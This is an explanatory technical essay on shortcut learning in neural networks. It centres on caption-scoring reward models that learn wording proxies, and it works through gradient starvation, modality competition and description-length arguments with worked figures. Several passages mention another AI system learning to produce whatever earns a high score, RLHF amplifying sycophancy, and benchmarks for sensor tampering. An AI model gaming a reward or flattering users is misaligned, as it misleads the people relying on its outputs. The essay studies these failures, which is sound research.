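# When gradient descent learns an easy proxy and neglects the intended signal

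## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Shortcut learning occurs when engineers train a neural network to respond to one property of its input, but the network learns to respond to a different property that predicts the same labels. The problem matters more when the network scores another AI system, because that system will learn to produce whatever earns a high score.

A reward model is a network that scores another system's outputs. One that judges captions should give a high score to a caption that describes its photograph and a low score to one that doesn't. Training it requires wrong captions as well as right ones, and an easy way to get wrong ones is to alter right ones by a rule. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined several test sets that other researchers had built this way. The rule can turn a sensible caption like "olives and grapes on a plate" into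 "olives and grapes inside a plate", which anyone can reject without seeing the photograph. A grammar checker and a model that rates the plausibility of sentences, neither of which receives the image, matched or beat the best of 17 image-and-text models on nine of ten test tasks.

Now suppose the reward model's training data have the same flaw. The intended signal is the property the designers want the model to respond to, which here is whether the caption matches the photograph. Odd wording is a proxy because it predicts the training labels but isn't the intended signal. The model could end up responding to the proxy alone or to both, and it could switch from one state to the other during training. The question is which of these happens and under what conditions.

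### How a reward model learns from pairs

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. It computes how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (these rates of change are the gradient), shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats with more examples. The designers' intent affects this procedure only through the examples and the loss.

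A feature is any property of the input that a network could compute and use, such as the clumsiness of a phrase or the presence of a plate. A channel is a separable part of the input that can carry a signal, such as the photograph or the caption. In the caption task, the proxy is entirely in the caption, but the intended signal is a relation between the caption and the photograph, so a network needs both to compute it.

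Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person, or sometimes another model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The network itself is typically a language model with an extra output that produces one number, as Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes. The link between scores and comparisons comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the network's score, turns this into

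$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

and the loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the model gives the right caption a score of 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the right caption is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17. If training widens the correct gap to 4, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to about 0.02. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability, so it shrinks from 0.31 to 0.02. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence therefore adds little training signal, whichever feature produced the ranking. This is the starting point for gradient starvation,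 in which one feature loses training signal because another already explains the labels.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

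*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this same loss for reward models that take an image, a question and an answer. Only the answer differs between the two sides of the subtraction, so a function that ignores the image can reach as low a loss as one that uses it, if the wording of the answers is enough to rank every pair correctly. One of the paper's datasets comes close to meeting that condition, because its makers produced the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, which leaves traces in the text.

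### Predictivity and availability

A network may not use the feature that best predicts the labels, so *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the fraction of training examples on which the feature agrees with the label. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a feature with value z, it is Pr(y = sign(z)), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Availability is how easily a given network extracts and uses the feature, and it has no single formula. Hermann and colleagues vary it by amplification, which makes a feature larger or repeats it in the input, and by nesting, which places it under layers of nonlinear transformation. In their synthetic images, amplification is the number of pixels an object covers.

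Some invented figures for the caption task show that one quantity doesn't fix the other:

| Feature of a caption pair | Predictivity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Which caption matches the photograph | 1.00 | low |
| Which caption has the more natural wording | 0.95 | high |
| Which caption is longer | 0.52 | high |
| Which caption names the object nearest the camera | 0.51 | low |

A feature's predictivity depends only on the dataset and can be calculated from the labels and feature values, while its availability also depends on the network. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the images by position and ignored shape. A convolutional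 network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken that shortcut, even though position would have been just as predictive.

Defining "available" as "whatever the network ended up using" would make the explanation circular. Hermann and colleagues avoid this by setting availability in the inputs, before any training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, instead test how well a simple linear classifier can read a feature from the activations of an untrained network. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained network better represented the one that had been easier to read before training. Hermann and colleagues also found that networks sometimes relied on the less predictive feature when it was available enough.

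### Three relations between proxy and labels

Discussions of shortcuts often merge three situations that call for different remedies. Imagine 1,000 caption pairs.

In one version, the wording and the photograph both point to the chosen caption in all 1,000 examples, so the proxy is fully redundant. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes the same situation with cows that always stand on grass and camels that always stand on sand. A classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds both label every picture correctly. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which one is wanted. Without it, the labels fit both equally well, and which one is learned depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

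If we change 50 of the pairs so that the wrong caption reads more smoothly, while the annotator still marks the right one, the proxy's predictivity becomes 0.95. A model that judges by wording alone now gets those 50 pairs wrong, which raises its training loss, and learning the intended signal would reduce that loss. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has the same kind of imperfect proxy, since background and bird type agree in 4,555 of its 4,795 training images.

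Even the best possible predictor may keep using an imperfect proxy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so the ink adds information about the label, and a model that ignored it would predict the training data worse. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the proxy's advantage. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a related result, that models trained on preferences can keep relying on a proxy even with unlimited examples, because the reliance comes from the distribution the examples are drawn from.

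In the remaining version, the annotators were in a hurry and marked the smooth wrong caption as the better one on those 50 pairs. The labels therefore follow the proxy where it differs from the intended signal. Wording now has a predictivity of 1.00 for the labels, compared with 0.95 for the true match. Even a perfect learner would learn the wrong thing from these labels, so the failure is hard to blame on gradient descent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this point formally. It assumes that the annotators' preference probabilities are known exactly and that the score can be any function, which rules out scarce data and a small network as causes. The resulting reward can still favour agreement with the user. Labels can also come from sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) concerns cases in which every sensor reads positive although the thing they should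 detect is absent.

Random labelling errors are less of a concern because networks tolerate many of them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) contrasts them with systematic errors, which push scores in one direction. In its example, a systematic error shifts a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12, which is small for any one pair but consistent across a whole class of prompts.

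Real preference data are a mixture, and it can be hard to tell which situation applies. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that when only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. They may have done so because lists help readers, or merely because the answer looked organised. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects similar evidence of preferences for longer answers and for answers that agree with the user's beliefs, and at least the preference for length is ambiguous in the same way.

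Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite an answer so that, as nearly as possible, only one feature changes, then compare which version people prefer with which version reward models score higher. A model's preference is more likely to come from the labels if people share it, whereas one they don't share goes beyond what its annotators preferred. Reward models favoured flattering answers at about the human rate, but they favoured jargon and vagueness far more than people did.

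### What "neglect" can mean

Neglecting the harder feature may mean never representing it, representing it without using it, or learning it late. All three can produce the same failure on a given test.

To find out whether a network represents a feature, researchers freeze the network and train a small classifier, called a decoder, to predict the feature from its internal activations. Hermann and Lampinen did this with images in which colour and shape were perfectly redundant. Colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained network, but shape was much less so, and in some layers it was harder to decode than before training. The untrained network is an essential baseline because a decoder can extract a fair amount of information from a network with random weights. Low decoding accuracy doesn't quite prove that a feature is absent, since a linear decoder can miss information that the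 network encodes nonlinearly.

A feature is present but unused when a decoder can recover it from a network's representations but the network's predictions don't depend on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images that placed an easy image (a handwritten 0 or 1) above a harder one, where either half perfectly predicted the label. On test images where the halves conflicted, accuracy in the worst-scoring group was 0%. When the lower half was another digit or an item of clothing, a decoder trained on balanced data could still recover it with high accuracy.

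Retraining the last layer worked less well when the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck. On a similar mix of digits and photographs, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that retraining raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained without the proxy. The same network could still tell vehicles from animals 97% of the time, so a network can keep the coarse part of a feature while losing the finer detail.

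Something similar happens in large models that are prompted to act as judges without being trained for it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when asked directly, correctly says that a park's name is not visible in a picture. When the same model judges other models' answers, it picks the one that invents a name.

Repeated measurements during training are needed to show that a feature is learned late. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tracked behaviour and decodability over time on artificial tasks with an easy proxy and a harder intended feature. Simpler and more predictive proxies delayed learning of the harder feature, but with a constant supply of fresh data, the network eventually learned it fully, even when the proxy was right 99% of the time. If training had stopped early, the network would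 have appeared not to learn the harder feature at all.

### Why a good held-out score cannot reveal the problem

The usual way to check a trained model is to measure its accuracy on a random part of the data held out from training. This detects memorisation but misses shortcuts, because the held-out examples come from the same process as the training examples and contain the same proxy.

Lee and colleagues define the set of all functions whose average loss on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Any two functions in this set agree on nearly every example from that distribution, so no test drawn from it can separate them. If the proxy is fully redundant, the set includes both the caption model that uses the photograph and the one that reads only the wording. D'Amour and colleagues showed that this ambiguity has practical effects. Networks that differed only in their training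 seed got equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently on tests for specific weaknesses.

If the proxy is imperfect, the held-out set contains evidence that the model relies on it, but the average score hides that evidence. A model that uses only wording scores 95% on the 1,000 pairs because it gets 950 right and the other 50 wrong. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal this, but requires knowing which pairs belong to each. Zou and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a benchmark for judges, where the less informative answer was correct in only 32% of cases. Judges scored above 65% overall, but their accuracy fell to around 55% when the researchers balanced the two kinds of case.

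When the labels follow the proxy, an engineer who uses the check to choose between models will choose the wrong one. The held-out labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, so the model that uses only the wording scores 100%, while the model that correctly matches captions to photographs scores 95%.

Better tests break the link between proxy and label, or remove an input, such as the image. Li and colleagues found that a model trained without images scored nearly as well as one trained with them, which shows that the data permit a text-only solution. Removing images only at test time shows instead how much a model trained with them relies on them. If its score barely drops, it hardly needed them on that test. Moya and colleagues use ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only on the surface, so any score gap between the two measures reliance on the surface.

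The most direct check is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data unlike the training data, but passing one is weaker evidence than failing one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that when several solutions fit the training data, a model can do well on one such test by accident and still fail another.

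## Why a fast-learned feature slows the learning of others

Pairs that the network already ranks correctly and confidently add little training signal, so a feature learned early can leave little signal for a slower one. How much remains depends mainly on how often the early feature is wrong, but the network's architecture also matters more than one might expect.

### One pull shared by every feature

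Take a classifier that gives each example a score f, with labels y of +1 or −1. The margin m = yf is positive when the classifier is right and large when it is also confident. For a reward model trained on pairs, the margin is the gap between the two scores, and the pairwise loss is the same as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). This loss falls as the margin rises, at the rate

$$g = \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

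This rate is the example's pull. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and gradient descent takes very small steps. Each weight then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = \text{mean over examples of } \; g\,y\,x_j$$

The product yx_j is positive when feature j points to the right label. The pull g is the same for every feature in the example, because it depends only on the total margin. The first feature to raise the margin therefore lowers the pull on all the others, including those that are just as accurate, an effect called gradient starvation.

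### Two features that always agree

Let a strong feature have the value 3y and a weak one the value y. Both are right on every example, so the proxy is fully redundant, and the only difference is size. In a one-layer linear model whose weights start at zero, the updates are

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 3g, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = g$$

so w₁ is always three times w₂. The strong feature contributes 3w₁ to the margin and the weak one contributes w₂, which makes the split 9 to 1 at every moment of training. The factor of three counts twice, once in how fast the weight grows and once in how much each unit of weight adds to the score. When the strong feature contributes 5, the weak one contributes 0.56. The shrinking pull slows both features equally and leaves the split alone.

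A second layer changes this. Give each feature its own path with two weights multiplied together, so that f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and write u_j = a_jb_j for the effective weight. Start every weight at 0.1, which puts both effective weights at 0.01. If s_j is the strength of feature j (3 or 1), then a_j changes at the rate s_jgb_j and b_j at the rate s_jga_j. The two stay equal, and the product rule gives

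$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = s_j\,g\,(a_j^2 + b_j^2) = 2\,s_j\,g\,u_j$$

An effective weight now grows in proportion to its current size, like money at compound interest. Dividing by u_j shows that ln u₁ rises at the rate 6g and ln u₂ at the rate 2g. The logarithm of the strong weight therefore always gains three times as much as the logarithm of the weak one:

$$\frac{u_1}{0.01} = \left(\frac{u_2}{0.01}\right)^{3}$$

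The strong feature contributes 5 when 3u₁ = 5, so u₁ is 1.667, or 167 times its starting value. The weak weight has grown by a factor of the cube root of 167, about 5.5, to 0.055, and the weak feature contributes 0.055. The strong feature now contributes roughly 91 times as much as the weak one.

By this point the pull has fallen from 0.49 to 0.006. Solving the equations for time shows that the strong feature's contribution takes about 8 units of time to reach 5, and about fifty times as long to get from 5 to 10. During the second period, the weak feature's contribution rises only from 0.055 to 0.069.

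Some of the lag occurs because a feature of strength 1 would take longer to learn even with no competitor. The rest is due to starvation. If the weak feature were trained alone in the same network, it would contribute about 2.5 by the time it contributes only 0.055 with the competitor present.

Papers sometimes conflate slow learning with gradient starvation. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the second term to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It approximates the loss near its minimum as a bowl that is steep in the weight-space directions for syntax and shallow in those for meaning. The gradient then comes mostly from the steep directions. But in such a bowl, progress in one direction doesn't change the gradient in the others, so learning syntax doesn't itself slow the learning of meaning. At most, the steep directions require smaller steps. The approximation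 therefore predicts a delay in learning meaning, but the delay would last about as long if the network had already learned the syntax.

The 91-to-1 split also depends on each feature having its own path. A survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), reports that long training takes fully connected linear networks, in which every input feeds every hidden unit, toward the same solution as a one-layer model, which here is a 9-to-1 split. Diagonal networks, which keep the inputs on separate paths, move toward sparse solutions that use few inputs, and in this example the sparsest solution uses only the strong feature. The weak feature's contribution keeps growing in such a network, but its share of the score tends to zero.

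### What the theorems establish for redundant features

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave gradient starvation its name. They considered two features that are equally strong but not equally common. Every example of one class contains the first feature, only a fraction λ contains the second, and neither appears in the other class. An example with both features pulls on both. An example with only the common feature pulls on that one alone, and pulls harder, because its margin is smaller. It follows that the common feature's contribution grows at least 1/λ times as fast as the rare one's. If training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ, its confidence in an example that contains only the rare feature is at most

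$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}$$

With λ = 0.1 and training to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%. With λ = 0.01, it is 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though the feature identifies the class perfectly whenever it appears.

The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer whose units already respond to different classes at the start of training, which is a strong assumption. Formally, it predicts a delay, because the limit rises toward 100% as training continues, but the delay is very long. At λ = 0.1, the limit doesn't reach 90% until the network's uncertainty about the common feature has fallen to about 3 in 10 billion.

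The same researchers tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, brightening every dog and darkening every cat. A standard network scored 100% on modified test images and 43.2% on the originals. They concluded that the most frequent feature had starved the others. Brightness was also very easy to extract, so the experiment can't show whether its frequency or its availability was responsible. They also didn't check whether the network represented the animals' shapes, so it may have done so without using them.

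In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues give a cleaner demonstration. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, so the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to classify every example correctly. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, even though the vertical one was about as informative as before. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, batch normalisation or a different optimiser.

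The paper's main theorem concerns very wide networks, in which training moves each weight so little that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. The neural tangent kernel describes training in this regime. For any two examples, it measures how much a gradient step on one changes the output on the other. The kernel also supplies a definition of a feature, as a direction along which the network's outputs on the training examples can change together, and each direction has a strength. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the fully trained network's response to feature 2:

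$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Here s₁ is the strength of feature 1 and z₂* is the final response to feature 2. The theorem proves this inequality for two features trained under the logistic loss with weight decay, when feature 1 is stronger and the two are weakly coupled, meaning that the same examples carry some of both. The inequality describes the end of training, so the predicted effect is permanent. The final response to the weaker feature is smaller than it would otherwise be, but it may still be well above zero.

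A complete and permanent loss requires other assumptions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, studied data in which one feature separates the classes with a single threshold, while the others need a more complicated rule. A harder feature might be 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so that no single threshold works. The features are independent once the label is known. They proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if its training converges, ends up depending on the simple feature alone. This holds even if there are thousands of harder features and each could classify the data perfectly.

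Their proof uses an earlier result that such a network converges to the function with the largest worst-case margin for a given total size of weights, so it doesn't require starvation during training. Under their assumptions, the simple feature gives more margin per unit of weight than any mixture of features. The main theorem covers the rich regime, in which the hidden layer adapts to the data. For the lazy regime, in which the hidden layer hardly changes, they proved only that on one specially built dataset the predicted class depends on the simple feature alone, although the score may still vary with the other features.

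They also looked for this dependence in real images by training a small network on the 2,048 outputs of a frozen image model. On Waterbirds, three directions in that 2,048-dimensional space almost completely determined the prediction. When the researchers kept an image's values along those three directions and took everything else from another image, accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5%. A second network trained without those directions still classified well, so the first had left useful information unused. Since the image model was frozen, this neglect arose entirely in the small network.

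### A proxy that is sometimes wrong

All of these results require a feature that predicts the correct label on every example containing it. Real proxies are usually wrong on some examples, and those examples continue to provide some training signal.

Suppose a proxy agrees with the label on a fraction p of examples, while a harder feature agrees on all of them. The network fits the proxy first and hasn't started on the harder feature. The logistic loss is lowest when the network's confidence in the proxy equals the proxy's accuracy, so it gives probability p to whichever label the proxy indicates. On the examples where the proxy is right, a fraction p of the total, the pull is 1 − p. On the rest, a fraction 1 − p, the network is confidently wrong and the pull is p. The harder feature points the right way in both groups, so its average pull is

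$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

For the proxy's own weight the two terms have opposite signs and cancel, which is why that weight has stopped moving.

| Proxy predictivity p | Average pull on the harder feature | Slowdown relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| not yet learned | 0.50 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 25 times |
| 1.00 | 0 (in the limit) | no bound |

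In the caption example, 50 of the 1,000 pairs have misleading wording. Each of these has a pull of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for each of the other 950, so the 50 misleading pairs supply half of the remaining signal.

The calculation predicts a delay for any p below 1, which agrees with the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, whose networks eventually learned the harder feature. Those networks had a constant supply of fresh data, however, and a network that sees the same 50 exceptions many times can memorise them. The exceptions' pull then disappears, the network can become more confident in the proxy on the remaining pairs, and the average pull falls toward zero, as it would if p were 1.

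*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple transformer, in which an attention layer selects parts of the input and a small fully connected network uses them to produce an answer. The fully connected network can memorise the training set before the attention layer has learned which parts to select. The gradient that reaches the attention layer is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. If the fully connected network's sensitivity to its input stays the same, a hundredfold drop in the loss lowers this limit tenfold, but the sensitivity can increase during memorisation, so the limit may fall more slowly. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) reviews earlier theory and makes the wider point that success on the training set, learning the signal and fitting noise can progress at different rates.

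If starvation causes the neglect, stopping the network from becoming too confident should help it learn the harder feature. *Gradient Starvation* proposes doing this with spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. In the wide-network equations, the penalty removes the coupling between features. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hardly any blond people are men, a network trained the usual way classified the hair colour of blond men correctly 40% of the time. A variant of the penalty, with four settings tuned for the task, raised this to 83%.

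The paper's other well-known result, on coloured digits, is weaker evidence than it looks. The penalty raised accuracy from 24% to 68% on a test set that reversed the link between colour and label. But the training labels contain deliberate errors, so a digit's shape matches its label at most 75% of the time, while colour matches it 80% or 90% of the time. A network can therefore fit the labels better by relying on colour over shape, and would do so even without starvation. The researchers also state that they used the test environment to tune the penalty.

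In the one-layer example with strengths 3 and 1, a penalty on confidence would stop training at a modest margin but leave the split between the features at 9 to 1, because both would still receive the same signal, scaled by their strengths.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that the problem is more general. It also uses the neural tangent kernel, but for linear networks trained with the squared loss on clustered data. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that training can learn independently of other patterns, and its eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it. After time t, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ is e^(−ηλt) times its initial value, where η is the learning rate. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so if most training examples fit the proxy, the network learns the patterns associated with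 the proxy first.

So far this is a delay, but Lim and colleagues also calculated what remains when training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin, the weight on the direction of a cluster that contains a share π of the data has the size

$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{V + \pi}$$

where V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters that fit the proxy hold 47.5% of the data each, and two that contradict it hold 2.5% each. When the clusters are tight, with V = 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, so the imbalance nearly vanishes once training is complete. When they are spread out, with V = 0.1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.20, and no amount of further training changes them. The same proxy can therefore cause a temporary delay or a permanent imbalance, depending on how much the examples vary.

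The formula in this second result describes the best linear predictor under the squared loss, so any method that found that predictor, not only gradient descent, would produce the same imbalance. Lim and colleagues also proved that as the spectral decoupling penalty becomes very strong, a linear network trained with the logistic loss approaches the same split between features as one trained with the squared loss. Limiting confidence therefore can't remove this kind of reliance on a proxy.

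Their evidence from larger networks is mixed. In one experiment, they placed a patch in the corner of digit images as a proxy and varied its size from 1 to 7 pixels across. Larger patches aligned better with the kernel's fastest patterns, as the theory predicts. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they identified the proxy by inspecting what the trained network predicted, then found that it aligned with the kernel better than the true label did. This result is consistent with the theory but isn't a prediction made in advance, because they had chosen the proxy by its effect on the network.

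### Networks with a separate path for each modality

Many multimodal networks resemble the diagonal network above. They process images in one encoder and text in another, then combine the results near the output, which is called late fusion. Each modality has its own path, but the paths learn from the same error, so a path that reduces the error quickly slows learning in the others.

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses this arrangement for a classification task with K classes and two modalities. In its model, each class has a characteristic feature in each modality. These features are usually clear, but with a small probability, μ₁ for the first modality and μ₂ for the second, the feature is too faint to identify the class. Each encoder has one layer, and the network adds the two encoders' outputs. The paper proves that a network trained on one modality alone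 learns it well, with a test error of about μ₁ or μ₂, because it errs only when the feature is faint. When both modalities are trained together, one encoder learns each class and the other barely learns it.

The competition is fierce because of the activation function, which is a power of its input when the input is small. If Γ measures how well an encoder has picked up its feature, the early updates follow

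$$\frac{d\Gamma}{dt} \propto \Gamma^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3$$

so growth is faster than exponential. Take q = 4 and let one encoder start at 0.011 and the other at 0.010. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has only reached 0.024. Small random differences in the starting weights can therefore decide the result. A modality with clearer features is more likely to win, but even a much weaker one has a chance that the theorem bounds away from zero for a network of fixed size.

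If the first modality wins with probability p₁ and the second with p₂, the joint network's test error is about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the test errors of networks trained on each modality alone. With error rates of 2% and 6% and a 70% chance that the better modality wins, the joint network's error is about 3.2%, which is worse than training on the better modality alone, although the joint network has strictly more information. It still classifies every training example correctly, including those where the winning modality is faint. Since it fails on similar test examples, it must have fitted those training examples in a way that doesn't generalise, much as a network can memorise a proxy's exceptions.

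The theorem gives only a weak lower bound on the losing encoder's test error. Used alone, that encoder has an error of at least 1/K, which is 1% with 100 classes, whereas random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. The proof also covers a limited number of training steps. During those steps, the losing features stay near their starting values until the training loss has almost converged, when little signal remains to change them. The theorem therefore predicts neglect for as long as anyone is likely to train, but it does not prove that the neglect is permanent.

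In linear networks, we can calculate how long learning one modality delays learning the other. Let the label be the sum of two inputs, y = x_A + x_B, which have variances of 4 and 1, respectively, and correlation ρ. A two-layer linear network has a separate path for each input, adds the paths' outputs at the end, and starts with tiny weights. Under squared loss, the factor shared by both paths' gradients is the remaining error.

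At first each weight grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the covariance of its input with the label. That is s_A = 4 + 2ρ for A and s_B = 1 + 2ρ for B, so the network learns A first, at a time t_A proportional to 1/s_A. By then B's weights have covered only a fraction s_B/s_A of the distance they need to grow, measured on a logarithmic scale. They must cover the rest at a new rate, the covariance of B with the part of the label that A can't explain, which is r_B = 1 − ρ². This gives

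$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{s_A - s_B}{r_B} = 1 + \frac{3}{1-\rho^2}$$

| Correlation between the inputs | Time to learn B, relative to A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 152 |
| 1 | never |

Between t_A and t_B, the network behaves as if it had only one modality. With uncorrelated inputs, B takes four times as long to learn as A because it is weaker. The rest of the delay comes from correlation between the inputs, which lets A explain part of what B would have explained.

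This single-modality phase disappears if the network combines the inputs in its first layer. With separate paths, the gradient for B's first weight is multiplied by B's own second weight, which is still tiny. With early fusion, the second weight is shared and grows as the network learns A, so B's first weight starts changing at the same time. In deeper networks, the phase lasts longer when the inputs are combined later, because B's signal passes through more layers that only B uses, and their weights are still near zero.

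In these equations, the network eventually learns B, though late, unless the inputs are perfectly correlated. It can neglect B permanently when it has more weights than the training data can determine. A can then fit every training example by itself, noise included, which leaves no error for B to reduce.

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured the gradients reaching each modality in a network trained on a graph of products with images and text. When both modalities passed through a shared graph network, the gradient for images, the weaker modality, faded quickly. Giving the images a route around the graph network made their gradient large at first, but it still faded as the text reduced the shared loss. Both gradients stayed large only when each modality also had its own loss. Gradients also fade when a network has learned everything useful for the task, so fading alone doesn't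 establish neglect. Measurements on real audio and video test more directly whether the weaker modality could have been learned.

A delay may also do lasting harm through an effect that these equations leave out. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that deep networks learn to combine two sources only if they receive both together during an early period of training. Disruption during this period reduced later performance, even though the experiments used stereo and multi-view images, whose sources are equally informative and of the same kind, so neither had a built-in advantage. The paper concludes that theoretical predictions of the end state are of little use for deep networks, because the early phase of training determines the outcome, and that results for wide, shallow networks don't carry over to the deep ones used in practice. If that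 is right, a network that spends early training on an easy proxy may be unable to make full use of the intended signal later, even if the proxy's mistakes keep supplying gradient.

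## How much data it takes for a complex feature to win

Gradient starvation can explain why a network is slow to stop relying on a proxy, but the number of different training examples matters too. A hard feature may not be worth learning from a small dataset, even with unlimited training time. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use this idea to predict how many examples a network needs before it switches from one feature to another.

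### A fixed cost and a cost per example

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the same photographs and captions, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. She could send a rule for predicting them, followed by corrections for its mistakes. A complex rule takes more bits to send than a simple one but may need fewer corrections. The minimum description length principle favours the rule that needs the fewest total bits for itself and its corrections.

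If a rule gives a label probability q, an efficient code needs −log₂ q bits to send that label. This is the usual training loss, measured in bits. The total for N examples is

$$J = L + N\ell$$

where L is the length of the rule and ℓ is the average cost of a label once Bob has the rule. Marty and colleagues propose that trained networks behave roughly as if they chose the rule with the smallest total. With few examples, L dominates and simple rules win. With many, the cost of the labels dominates and the most accurate rule wins, however complex it is.

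If the proxy's rule has length L_s and costs ℓ_s per label, and the intended signal's rule has length L_c and costs ℓ_c per label, the two totals are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{L_c - L_s}{\ell_s - \ell_c}$$

This is the complexity gap divided by the gain per example. For a proxy with predictivity p, the best rule gives probability p to the label that the proxy indicates, and its average cost per label is

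$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the intended signal is always right, its cost per label is zero, so the gain per example is H(p). With a complexity gap of 2,000 bits, the crossovers are:

| Proxy predictivity | Gain per example (bits) | Examples at crossover | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.811 | 2,500 | 620 |
| 0.90 | 0.469 | 4,300 | 430 |
| 0.95 | 0.286 | 7,000 | 350 |
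| 0.99 | 0.081 | 24,800 | 250 |
| 1.00 | 0 | never | none exist |

A fully redundant proxy needs no corrections, so the longer rule never repays its cost.

The last column varies much less than the one before it. A more reliable proxy has fewer exceptions, but each is more surprising and takes more bits to correct. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how many examples contradict the proxy. For the 1,000 caption pairs, which include 50 exceptions, correcting a rule based on wording takes 286 bits. Adding 9,000 pairs in which the wording and the photograph agree would raise this only to 454 bits. Adding 9,000 pairs with the original mixture would raise it to 2,864 bits, enough to cover the gap of 2,000 bits.

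### Estimating a feature's cost from how fast it is learned

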